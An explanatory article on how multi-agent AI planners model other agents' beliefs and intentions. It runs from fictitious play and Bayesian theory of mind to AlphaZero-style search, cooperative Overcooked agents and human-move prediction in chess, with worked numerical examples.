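# Explicit models of other agents' beliefs and intentions in multi-agent AI planners

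## Planning when other agents also act

In artificial intelligence, agent modelling means building models that predict what another agent wants, believes or will do. A system needs such a model whenever the result of its action depends on another agent's choice. A self-driving car merging into traffic has to consider whether the next driver will brake, and a poker program has to estimate what cards an opponent who raises is holding. The older name is "opponent modelling" because much of the early research dealt with chess and similar contests, but the same methods also work for teammates, customers and pupils.

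*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) surveys the field and defines an agent model as a function that takes some part of the recorded interaction and returns a prediction about the other agent. The prediction may concern the agent's next action, its goal or plan, or a general manner of play such as "aggressive" or "defensive". The definition is broad enough to include both a tally of an agent's past moves and a simulation of its reasoning.

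### A bargain with hidden limits

Suppose a program sells an item to a human buyer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a game of this kind in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*. The seller has a private production cost and the buyer has a private maximum budget. If they agree on a price, the seller earns the price minus the cost and the buyer earns the budget minus the price. Otherwise, both earn nothing. If the cost is 40 and the budget is 100, any price in between leaves both better off, but neither side knows how wide that range is.

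The simplest thing the program could have is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Part of a policy might be "Open at 80; if the buyer counters below 60, come down to 70 half the time and otherwise hold." A program can follow a policy without looking ahead, whereas a planner chooses an action by comparing the predicted consequences of several. To compare opening prices of 80 and 65, it might simulate how the negotiation would continue from each. In one such simulation, called a rollout, the program asks 80, the buyer offers 60, the program asks 70, and the buyer accepts, for a profit of 30. A planner usually averages over many rollouts. Long rollouts take a lot of computation, so it may stop after a few steps and use a value function, which estimates how well a player will do from a given situation onward. For example, the value function might give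 22 for "the buyer has just refused 80 and two turns remain".

The buyer speaks every second line of that rollout, so the planner has to generate those lines too. This means the seller needs a model of the buyer as well as of the environment, whereas a program that steers a rover across empty ground can work with a model of the ground alone.

The program cannot see the buyer's budget, so it also needs a belief about it. In the technical sense, a belief is a probability distribution over facts that an agent cannot see, and the word does not imply conviction or an inner life. For example, the program might start with equal probabilities for budgets of 60, 80 and 100, and the buyer might then refuse a price of 75. A buyer with 60 would always refuse that price. If a buyer with 80 would refuse half the time and one with 100 a fifth of the time, the program can multiply each starting probability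 by the chance of refusal at that budget, then rescale the results to add up to 100 per cent. Its new belief is about 59, 29 and 12 per cent for the three budgets. The program would need a further model to represent what the buyer believes, for instance about the seller's cost.

Once the program has predicted the buyer's behaviour, it can look for a best response, meaning a policy that earns the most on average against that behaviour. Against a buyer who accepts anything up to 90, the best response is to ask 90. Liu and colleagues prove that in their negotiation games no single policy is a best response to every buyer. Such a policy would have made a model of the particular buyer unnecessary.

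The cautious alternative is to prepare for the worst possible opponent and ignore the actual one. This can mean winning less often against a weak opponent, but a policy that closely fits one opponent can be easy for another to beat. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) reports both effects in a simplified soccer game. Against a hand-built player with weaknesses, a learner that assumed a worst-case opponent won 53.7 per cent of its games, while a learner without that assumption won 76.3 per cent. When each faced an opponent optimized to beat it, the cautious learner won 37.5 per cent of its games and the other lost every game.

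### Fictitious play

Fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, is one of the earliest and simplest methods for predicting an opponent's moves and responding to them. Each player counts the other's past moves, treats their frequencies as the probabilities of the next move, and chooses the best response to those probabilities.

For example, the buyer and the seller meet every morning to trade an identical item. The seller writes an asking price on a slip, and the buyer writes the most she will pay that day. They open the slips together and trade at the asking price if the buyer's number is at least as high. The only permitted numbers are 50, 70 and 90. After ten mornings the buyer has written 50 twice, 70 five times and 90 three times, so the predicted probabilities for the eleventh morning are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The seller's cost is still 40.

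| Asking price | Chance that the buyer's number is high enough | Profit if it sells | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 10 | 10 |
| 70 | 0.8 | 30 | 24 |
| 90 | 0.3 | 50 | 15 |

The seller asks 70. If the buyer now writes 90 every morning, the frequency of 90 rises. After the fifth such morning, the expected profit is 26 for asking 70 and about 26.7 for asking 90, so the seller switches to 90.

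The method represents very little about the buyer and leaves out her budget. A buyer with 100 to spend who offers 50 to drive the price down produces the same tally as a buyer who has only 50 that day. The method also assumes that she draws her offers from a fixed distribution, and it plans the seller's replies only one round ahead, so the seller never considers that a low price today may teach her to hold out tomorrow.

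The method gives odd results when both sides use it. Albrecht and colleagues trace two such players through rock-paper-scissors. Both throw rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, and then rock again. Over the long run, the frequency of each throw approaches one third, which matches the game's only Nash equilibrium (a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own). But the players repeat the same throw in long runs, which anyone watching could exploit.

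If the player adds suitably shrinking random noise to the expected profits before choosing, the method becomes "smooth" fictitious play, which has a strong guarantee that Liu and colleagues restate. The expected shortfall in total earnings, compared with the best single policy the player could have picked in hindsight, grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. The shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero, whatever the opponent does, even though the agent model is wrong about an opponent who changes. A planner can thus do respectably with a model that contains no psychology, but the guarantee only covers comparisons with fixed policies, not what a seller might have earned by steering the buyer's habits.

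### From tables to networks

Keeping separate tallies for different circumstances can improve the predictions. They could show, for example, that the buyer writes 50 only after she has overpaid the day before. But the number of tallies grows quickly. With three possible numbers and a memory of the last five mornings, there are 3⁵ = 243 tallies, and most stay nearly empty for a long time. Counting fails altogether when the parties bargain in free text, because people hardly ever repeat a message word for word.

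Here the table is replaced by a neural network, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until the network can turn a description of the bargaining into a useful policy, value or prediction, even in new situations. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, so it can write the seller's messages and, with different instructions, the buyer's likely replies.

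Behavioural cloning is one of two common ways to train a network to act as a policy. The network trains on records of human bargaining until it gives high probability to what the human did in each recorded situation. Albrecht and colleagues describe fitting agent models the same way, as learning from pairs of situations and observed actions. A program can use the cloned policy to choose its own actions, or a planner can use the same policy as an agent model to generate the buyer's lines in a rollout.

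Self-play does not need the records. The system bargains against copies of itself and improves from the results, which is how TD-Gammon reached champion level at backgammon in the 1990s. A seller trained this way has practiced only against buyers that the system itself produced. Liu and colleagues object that the unexploitable policies self-play aims for can be too conservative against a particular counterpart, especially in games that mix competition with cooperation.

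### Explicit and implicit models

The tally in fictitious play is an explicit agent model because an engineer can read a prediction directly from it, here probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for what the buyer will write tomorrow. Albrecht and Stone contrast this with implicit modelling, in which other structures encode something about the other agent but no component makes predictions about it. One of their examples is a program with several ready-made policies, each good against some kind of opponent, that learns to follow whichever does best.

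The two can produce identical behaviour. Instead of a tally, the seller could keep a ledger with one running total for each asking price. Every morning, after the slips are open, it would add to each total what that price would have earned. After the ten mornings above, the totals would be 100 for asking 50, 240 for asking 70 and 150 for asking 90. Divided by ten, these are the expected profits in the table. The ledger seller will ask 70 whenever the tally seller does and will switch to 90 on the same morning, even though it keeps no prediction about the buyer. *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games* (Camerer and Ho, 1999) established the general result that reinforcing every option by what it would have earned gives exactly the expected payoffs of a weighted form of fictitious play. When Camerer and Ho fitted their model to experimental data, they found that people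 gave the payoffs of options they had not chosen roughly half the weight of payoffs they had received.

So only a change in conditions can show which kind of seller one is facing. Suppose the seller's cost rises from 40 to 60. The tally seller recomputes at once. Asking 70 now brings 0.8 × 10 = 8 and asking 90 brings 0.3 × 30 = 9, so it moves to 90 the next morning. The ledger seller still has its old totals. If the buyer's habits stay the same, the total for 90 gains one unit a morning on the total for 70 and takes about ninety mornings to catch up. The tally seller's faster response illustrates an advantage that Albrecht and Stone claim for explicit models, which is that they are separate from the planning and so can be used by a different planner. They add that explicit models are easier to inspect, while implicit ones may gain from merging prediction and planning.

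The ledger still contains information about the buyer, although nobody designed it to hold a tally of what she wrote. Anyone who knows the original cost can divide 240 by 30 to learn that she wrote 70 or more on eight mornings, and 150 by 50 to learn that she wrote 90 on three.

A trained network can learn to represent its partner's abilities without a component built for that purpose. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained a network with a memory to play a cooperative cooking game, rewarding it only for soup. Its partners differed in how quickly they could prepare ingredients and how quickly they could serve, and the agent could decide which of the two jobs its partner did. They then fitted linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal state, to the agent's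 memory. At the start of an episode, the probes predicted the partner's speeds no better than a baseline fitted to random data, but their accuracy rose as the episode went on. Accuracy stayed much lower for agents trained without the ability to direct their partners.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, but this agent probably did use what the probes found. When the researchers replaced its partner halfway through with one that had the opposite strengths, the agent moved the new partner to the other job. The probes recovered a pair of speeds, which is very different from a goal or a belief.

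An agent can also play well with hardly any usable prediction of its opponent. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, divide play into forecasting the opponent's move from the history, finding the best response to that forecast, and taking an action that earns a payoff. They tested language models at repeated hide-and-seek against programs with known rules, so the true probability of each next move was known. Training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on good actions raised its score as seeker from −13.5 to +2.3 per fifty-round match against one such opponent. A variant of the training also improved play, but the model's forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.131, against 0.052 for a constant guess of one half, though this was measured on only six short matches. The larger GPT-5.4 was also limited by its inference about the opponent. It chose the best action in 67 per cent of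 test decisions, and in 96 per cent once the researchers supplied the opponent's true beliefs. Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, point out that in bargaining, too, an assistant may reach a good deal without accurately predicting the other person's response.

A system's skill at dealing with people is therefore poor evidence of how much it represents about them. Judging that requires examining the model itself, whether it is a separate component or spread through a policy, to see how much of a mind it contains. A model of the buyer might include only her habits, or also her budget, what she wants, what she thinks the seller's cost is, and a process that turns these into her next offer. If a model of a person became detailed enough, it might itself be a being that matters morally, and a planner that ran it through thousands of hard bargains and then deleted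 it might be wronging it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls moral harm to minds inside an AI's own computations "mindcrime".

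## Degrees of psychology in a model of another agent

Most models of another agent contain more psychology than a tally of its offers but less than a full simulation of its reasoning. A model's place on this scale depends on how many kinds of mental state it represents, how those states connect, and whether the planner simulates them as a process. Four questions help place a particular system on the scale.

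1. Which mental states does the model represent? It might include wants, beliefs, perceptions, intentions or moods. A habit of offering 70 is a fact about the buyer's behaviour, and a model can record it without representing any state of her mind.
2. Do the states interact to produce behaviour? Someone who thinks a shop is about to close will hurry only if she also wants something from it. A model could store the belief and the want as separate entries that never affect each other.
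3. Does the planner run the model step by step, or does it only take an average or look up an answer?
4. Does anything persist between uses? A simulated buyer might carry a grudge from one bargain into the next, or the planner might build her afresh for every offer and then discard her.

### A probability over types

The poorest case is a probability distribution over types, where a type is a label for one kind of agent the planner might face. Let the program be the buyer this time. The seller is either patient or impatient, and the program starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. A patient seller refuses a low offer with probability 0.8 and an impatient one with probability 0.3. After two refusals, the program updates as it did for the buyer's budget:

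- patient: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32
- impatient: 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.045

Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives an updated, or posterior, probability of about 0.88 that the seller is patient. The program predicts the reply to a third low offer by averaging over the types, which gives about a 74 per cent chance of refusal (0.88 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.3).

This model of the seller contains hardly any psychology. "Patient" is the engineer's name for a refusal rate of 0.8, and the arithmetic would be the same for two kinds of faulty vending machine. The model contains no wants or beliefs that could interact. The 74 per cent is an average across the two kinds of seller, and neither kind refuses at that rate. The posterior persists from one offer to the next, but it is the planner's record of the seller, and the model doesn't represent the seller's memory of receiving a low offer.

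The method also depends heavily on which types are listed. If the real seller always refuses low offers, ten refusals will push the probability of "patient" above 99.99 per cent, but the program will still give the next low offer a one-in-five chance of success.

The economist John Harsanyi introduced much fuller types to handle a harder problem. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) considers players who do not know each other's payoffs. A seller's price depends on what he expects the buyer's budget to be, on what he thinks she expects his cost to be, and so on without end. To avoid this regress, Harsanyi imagined that chance draws each player from a population of possible types. Each player learns only their own type, but everyone knows the probabilities of the draw. A type is a list of attributes that determines both what the player stands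 to gain and what the player believes about the others. Two sellers with the same cost of 40 are different types if one is sure that the buyer has 100 to spend and the other thinks 60 is just as likely, and the first has more reason to hold out for a higher price.

Beliefs do appear in Harsanyi's types, but only as given. Harsanyi did not model the seeing or reasoning that produced them.

Some current negotiation programs use type posteriors in which each type is a set of preferences. The program described in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) keeps a finite list of hypotheses about another party, each giving the weight that the party puts on every issue and how much it likes every option. The program updates the probabilities of these hypotheses from the party's offers and from what it says, which a language model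 reduces to a target and a stance, such as "price" and "prefers". If price carries 60 per cent of the weight under one hypothesis and 20 per cent under another, the remark "price is what matters to us" triples the odds of the first against the second.

Konishi and colleagues tested this on a simulated dispute over a sports facility, with six parties, 24 rounds and 720 possible deals, only three of them acceptable to everyone. They ran each method 500 times. All six parties agreed in 62 per cent of runs when every party made estimates from both offers and talk, in 56 per cent when they used offers alone, and in 37 per cent when language models negotiated without explicit estimates. When only the leading party made estimates, adding talk made little difference (46 per cent with it, 45 per cent without).

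Unlike the two-type model, this model represents what the other party wants, but it leaves out what that party believes. It also assumes that the party speaks honestly and follows a particular concession schedule, so a bluff about price would make the model's estimates wrong.

### Bayesian theory of mind

A model with both beliefs and desires can explain behaviour that neither would explain alone. Suppose a hungry student leaves his office for lunch. He can see a Korean food truck in the near parking spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch an animation of this walk judge that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find a Mexican truck behind the building, although none appears in the scene.

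*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) presents a model that makes the same inference. The model's name, Bayesian theory of mind, comes from the psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use them to predict behaviour.

The model starts with a planner for the student. It represents his desires as a number for each truck and his belief as a probability for each possible occupant of the hidden spot. Each step carries a small penalty. As he walks, more of the scene comes into his line of sight and he updates his belief. The planner works out how good each move is, given what he currently believes and wants. He usually makes the best move but sometimes a worse one.

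The observer then runs this planner in reverse. It considers many combinations of belief and desire, calculates how probable the observed walk would be under each, and applies Bayes' rule. For a single action, the formula is

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

Here A is the action, D the student's desires, P what he sees, S the situation, and B₀ and B₁ his beliefs before and after he looks. From left to right, the factors on the right-hand side represent planning, learning from what he sees, seeing, and the observer's starting assumptions.

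The observer has to infer beliefs and desires together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a Korean lunch is worth 40 to the student, who likes Lebanese food less, and each step he walks subtracts 1 from that value. The Korean truck is 5 steps away, so going straight there is worth 35. The far spot is 15 steps away, and walking there and then back to the Korean truck takes 25 steps. If a Mexican lunch is worth 80 and he thinks the Mexican truck is at the far spot with probability p, the detour is worth 65p + 15(1 − p), which is more than 35 only when p is above 0.4. If the Mexican lunch is worth 100, a p of 0.29 is enough. If it is worth 50, the detour is never better than going straight, however sure he is. A detour is therefore evidence of some combination of desire and confidence, and the less he wants Mexican food, the more confident he must be to take it.

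Baker and colleagues compared the model with human judges in two experiments. In the first, 16 people watched 73 animated walks that differed in the layout of the buildings, the starting point, the path and the trucks present. They rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had believed about the far spot before setting out. In the second, 176 people recruited online saw 19 walks by someone looking for the best available of three food carts. These participants knew his order of preference but could not see the carts, and they judged from his path where each cart stood.

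The researchers also tested three simpler models. In one, the agent always knows where everything is. In another, the agent incurs no penalty for walking. The third has no mental states and maps cues such as movement towards a truck directly onto ratings. The table gives each model's correlation with the average human judgement on scenarios not used for fitting.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden cart locations |
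|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows the truth | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Removing the agent's uncertainty worsens predictions about desires as well as beliefs, which suggests that the connection between the two matters. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011), an earlier paper with the same design as the first experiment, tested a model in which the student has beliefs but does not update them when he sees something new. Without updating, the correlation for desires fell from 0.90 to 0.61, and for beliefs from 0.76 to 0.39.

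The evidence is weaker than it appears from the main correlations. The 73 walks fall into seven basic kinds, and the human ratings of desire hardly varied within each kind. Once Baker and colleagues controlled for the kind of walk, the model's predictions of desire for individual scenarios were almost uncorrelated with the ratings (0.07).

The experiments also tested how people interpret a figure on a screen, so there was no real student whose beliefs could be checked. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that people may credit each other with more rationality than they have. If so, the model could correctly predict the judges' interpretations but not how someone would actually behave, which is what a planner needs to predict.

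Even so, the model is much richer than a posterior over types. It represents desires, beliefs and perceptions, which interact to produce each step the simulated student takes. His belief changes during the walk, so the model simulates a process over time. But his desires and beliefs concern only a few trucks and parking spots, his desires never change, and nothing carries over to the next walk. He also has no beliefs about other people's beliefs.

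Other agent models differ from these two in how much psychology they include. A policy that imitates recorded human moves can predict well without explicitly representing mental states. Some networks compress behaviour into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that the network uses for prediction. *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) uses one embedding for an agent's lasting traits and another for its current mental state. Models with nested beliefs give the simulated agent beliefs about what others, including the planner, believe. Generative simulators include the most psychology. In these, a language model produces a particular person's likely words and actions from a description or an interview, and it can in principle refer to any mental state that people can put into words.

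### Accuracy and internal detail

A model can predict a person better without containing more of that person's mind. The motion-cue model is some evidence of this, since it nearly matched the full model's correlation with judgements about beliefs (0.77 against 0.78) without representing beliefs. Its accuracy did not transfer well. Baker and colleagues had to fit ten weights to achieve it and 48 new ones for the second experiment, where the cues did much worse. But a large enough lookup table could avoid that problem, still without representing beliefs.

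Consider again the game in which a buyer and a seller write numbers on slips each morning. Suppose the buyer thinks hard about her number, but what she writes depends only on the asking prices she has seen so far. With three possible prices, there are 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3⁹ = 29,524 possible price histories over the ten mornings. The planner could predict her perfectly by looking up her number in a table with one entry for each history. The table would fit in a small file and represent no mental states.

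The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), describes a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything a person could type at any point in an hour-long conversation. If the programmers chose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give, the machine would converse as well as she does. Block concludes that it still "has the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever remark in advance. He compares it to a man who appears to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is only passing each one's moves to the other.

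Block allows that intelligent beings, such as Martians, could process information quite differently from humans. He thinks the machine lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, which he admits he cannot define. Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine is unintelligent but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings.

No one could build the conversational lookup table. Yudkowsky (2008), in *GAZP vs. GLUT*, estimates that even twenty remarks of ten words each, from an 850-word vocabulary, would need 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵ entries. The case is still useful because the table is assumed to be perfectly accurate, which leaves only the question of what is inside it.

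The computer scientist Drew McDermott thinks Block dismisses the table too quickly. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) points out that if someone had a working computational model of a human mind, automatic program transformations could in principle turn it into a table that behaves identically for an hour. Programmers would not need to invent the replies. McDermott argues that anyone who would credit the original program with mental states should credit the table too. The table would also have to store the delays between characters, since Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

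This shows that a table can preserve a lot of information about a mind, but it is less clear that it preserves the thinking. Someone can look up 37 × 54 in a multiplication table and get 1,998 without multiplying, because whoever filled in the table already did the multiplication. Similarly, a stored delay records how long Aunt Bertha would have thought, but no one has to think during the delay. If mental states depend on a process, we should look for them where that process ran.

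For the conversational table, that could be the construction stage. Yudkowsky notes that the obvious way to fill a table of everything a human brain might do is to run a specification of the brain on every possible input, which would create an enormous number of people, some of them in extreme pain. Someone who inspected only the finished planner would see a harmless-looking file. A search for mindcrime would therefore have to cover both how the developers produced the planner's stored predictions and what the planner computes while bargaining.

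A model can also have internal detail without being accurate. A merchant in a simulated town might have debts, a fear of thieves and a memory of every customer. A program updates all of this continuously, so that a bad morning makes him suspicious in the afternoon and a large debt makes him accept prices he would otherwise refuse. He resembles no real person, and a planner that used him to predict a human seller would do badly. Yet he has many connected mental states that run as a process and persist from one bargain to the next. If a simulation like this could ever matter morally, it could be harmed whether or not it resembled a real person.

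A planner could build such a merchant by mistake. If the other agent is a ten-line script that refuses every price above 70, and the planner explains each refusal by adding another grievance or fear to its model, the model becomes more detailed but no more accurate.

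## Search that treats the opponent as a copy of the planner

A planner that has no information about its opponent can assume that the opponent chooses moves as the planner would in the same position. Most strong chess and Go programs work this way. The assumption requires no data about the opponent and has produced play far above the human level, but it predicts people poorly and can work even worse when the planner has to cooperate with them.

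### Minimax

Suppose the planner chooses left or right, the opponent sees this choice and then chooses left or right itself, and the planner receives a score that the opponent wants to keep low. The scores below are from *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019).

| Planner's move | Score if the opponent goes left | Score if the opponent goes right |
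|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 8 |
| Right | 3 | 7 |

Whichever way the planner goes, the opponent's best reply is left, so the planner is guaranteed at least 1 for going left and 3 for going right, and it goes right. This is the minimax rule, which gives each move the minimum score that any reply allows and picks the move with the maximum, here max(min(1, 8), min(3, 7)) = 3. In a longer game, the program alternates minimum and maximum as far ahead as it can search, and an evaluation function scores the positions where it stops.

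This calculation assumes that the opponent uses the planner's own scores, prefers low ones instead of high ones, and never makes a mistake. If the real opponent is weaker, the planner does at least as well as it predicted, but it can miss a better move. Against an opponent who always goes right, for example, the planner gets 7, when it could have gotten 8 by going left.

### What AlphaZero copies

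*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) entirely from self-play. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, then the champion chess program.

AlphaZero uses one neural network to supply moves and values for both sides. It presents the board from the viewpoint of the player to move, and the network returns a probability for each move and a value between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win) for that player. Because one player's gain is the other's loss, a position worth −0.2 to the opponent is worth +0.2 to the planner.

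The program uses these outputs in Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations through repeated simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and works down the tree, always taking the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √(total visits to all moves here) / (1 + N)

Here Q is the move's average value so far for the player making it, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of earlier simulations that took it, and c is a constant that controls how much weight P gets.

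For example, suppose it is the opponent's turn in the tree and c is 1. Reply A has probability 0.7, eight visits and an average value of −0.1 to the opponent. Reply B has probability 0.3, one visit and an average value of +0.4. The formula gives −0.1 + 0.7 × 3/9 ≈ 0.13 for A and 0.4 + 0.3 × 3/2 = 0.85 for B, so the next simulation follows B, the worse reply for the planner. When the simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, it calls the network once and carries the value back up, flipping the sign at each turn.

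AlphaZero ran 800 of these simulations for every move in training. It then adjusted the network to predict both the search's choices and the result of the game, so later versions could find good moves with less searching. The search evaluates a move by averaging the values of the positions explored below it. Silver and colleagues argue that the network's errors tend to cancel out in this average, whereas minimax passes the largest error up to the top of the tree.

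### How much of a copy runs

AlphaZero simulates its opponent as a copy of itself, but one that searches less than a real copy would. Another AlphaZero would start its turn with a fresh search of 800 simulations. In the planner's tree, a new position on the opponent's turn gets a single call to the network. The opponent's replies improve as later simulations pass through that position, but every position in the tree shares the planner's 800 simulations.

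Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tried a fuller copy of the opponent. They trained programs to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program that learns much as AlphaZero does. The faster version of their search took KataGo's replies directly from KataGo's network. A "recursive" version ran KataGo's whole search at each of KataGo's turns, which multiplies the computation by the size of that search. If each side used 800 simulations, a single move would take roughly 800 × 800 = 640,000 network calls. The simulated KataGo would still predict its own opponent without a nested search, and adding one would bring the total to about 512 million calls. The nesting has to end at some level with a simulated player that does no search.

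The more accurate copy can help the planner win more games. One attacking program, trained only against KataGo without search, was tested against a KataGo that searched only eight visits per move. It won 88 per cent of games with the recursive version and 15 per cent with the version that needs less computation.

Designers may also leave out the other player's search deliberately. *Learned Belief Search* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) let one player search while the partner followed a fixed policy in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Performance fell when several players searched independently, because each inferred the hidden cards by assuming that the others were not searching.

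AlphaZero's only model of how its opponent thinks is therefore its own policy, which turns board positions into move probabilities. The simulated opponent aims only to minimize the planner's score. It has no beliefs of its own, since both players see the whole board, unlike in poker or Stratego. The search cannot represent an opponent who has overlooked a threat or who would be happy with a draw. KataGo's network does predict the opponent's next move, but KataGo uses this prediction only to speed up training, not during play. A copy of a richer policy would model more of the opponent's thinking, as when a language model simulates an opponent with its own weights.

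### Giving the copy its own goal

*Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) introduces Self Other-Modeling, a method that gives the copy a separate goal. In one of the paper's games, two agents collect coins of three colours from a grid. Each agent is assigned a colour that is hidden from the other. Both earn points for coins of either agent's colour and lose points for the third, so each needs to work out the other's colour.

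An agent's network takes in the state of the game, the agent's goal and its guess about the partner's goal, and returns move probabilities. To interpret the partner, the agent runs the same network from the partner's position with the two goals swapped. It then adjusts its guess, but not the network's weights, to make the partner's last move more probable. Suppose the partner steps left, and the agent would step left from that position with probability 0.7 if its goal colour were cyan, 0.2 if orange and 0.1 if red. The guess shifts towards cyan. After ten such adjustments, the agent acts as if the most likely colour were certain.

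Agents using Self Other-Modeling learned to collect more coins of their partner's colour than of the worthless one. Two other methods predicted the partner's next action about half the time but never learned to distinguish those colours. In a competitive game over scarce ingredients, agents using Self Other-Modeling won about 75 to 80 per cent of games against agents without it. Across the games, they correctly identified the other agent's goal in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of episodes.

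Like Bayesian theory of mind, the method infers goals from actions by running a planner in reverse, but it uses the agent's own policy as the planner. The copy of the agent that stands in for the opponent can have a different goal, but only one from a fixed list. The method cannot represent an opponent that is mistaken about the agent's goal, because it gives the copy the agent's true goal in place of the opponent's guess.

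The method also needs the agent to know how to play the other's role. In a third game, one agent must stand on a switch to hold a door open while the other walks through. An agent that had only stood on switches could not use its own policy to infer which door someone was heading for, so every agent had to learn both roles. Raileanu and colleagues leave partners who differ from the agent in other ways to future work.

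### Cooking with people

The copy assumption is riskier when both players share the score. In the table above, a planner that expects its partner to choose perfectly would go left to get 8. If the partner then goes left by mistake, both get 1, the worst result in the game.

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks make soup from three onions and serve it for 20 points. For each of five kitchens, the researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people and used behavioural cloning on half of the data to model a human player. They trained one agent in self-play, another in a population of three agents that learned together, and a third mainly with the human model as its partner. A second human model, cloned from the other half of the data, stood in for a person in simulated tests. With this partner, the self-play and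 population agents scored far less than with agents trained the same way, and struggled to match an agent that only imitated people.

The researchers then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than both other agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against self-play). That analysis excluded 41 games, including some in which people did nothing or got in the agent's way on purpose. With those games included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

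The self-play agents' behavior helps explain the difference. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually acted as though everyone would go round in the same direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The agent trained with the human model tended to adapt to the person's route.

A wrong model of a person can also do harm. When a search planner used the first clone to predict the second, the pair often got stuck in loops and earned little or nothing for the rest of the game. The researchers had made all the players deterministic to limit the computation the search needed, so nothing broke the loops.

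Carroll and colleagues consider whether their main result arose merely because the clone's erratic play exposed the agent to more situations. They doubt it, but later work suggests that variety does help. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with four agents in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only the agent trained on a diverse set of conventions beat 3.25, the average score with an expert human partner. An agent trained with partners of varied skill or routine may still miss what a person wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent trained with a varied pool of partners that ignored a player's preference for tomatoes and ruined the soup by adding onions.

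Some work from 2025 trains agents to adapt during the game, as Mon-Williams and colleagues' agent adapted when its partner's strengths changed. *CooT* (2025) uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to coordinate with a partner based on the record of their play. In its human study, each person plays with seven agents in each of three kitchens, so the results can show how the same person plays with different agents. Carroll and colleagues' design did not allow this comparison.

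### Predicting human chess moves

Weakening a strong program does not make it a good model of a weak player. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) limited Stockfish to 15 different search depths and found that the stronger versions predicted players' moves better at almost every skill level. Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, predicted more human moves than Stockfish, but did so about equally well for weak and strong players.

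Their alternative, Maia, uses AlphaZero's type of network but learns from human games on the website Lichess and chooses moves without search. They trained nine versions on players with different ratings, and each predicted best near the rating it had trained on. *Maia-2* (2024) combined the skill levels in one model. Allie, the model in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), also predicts how long a person will think and when they will resign. Maia-3, from Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, takes in the board, the seven previous positions and both players' ratings. Monroe and colleagues compare the models on 884,049 positions from fast games:

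| Model | Human moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Maia (version closest to the player's rating) | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| Allie without search | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

No model could predict players' moves with near 100 per cent accuracy. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), which adapts Maia-2 to individual players from small numbers of games, points out that even the same player will not always make the same move in the same position.

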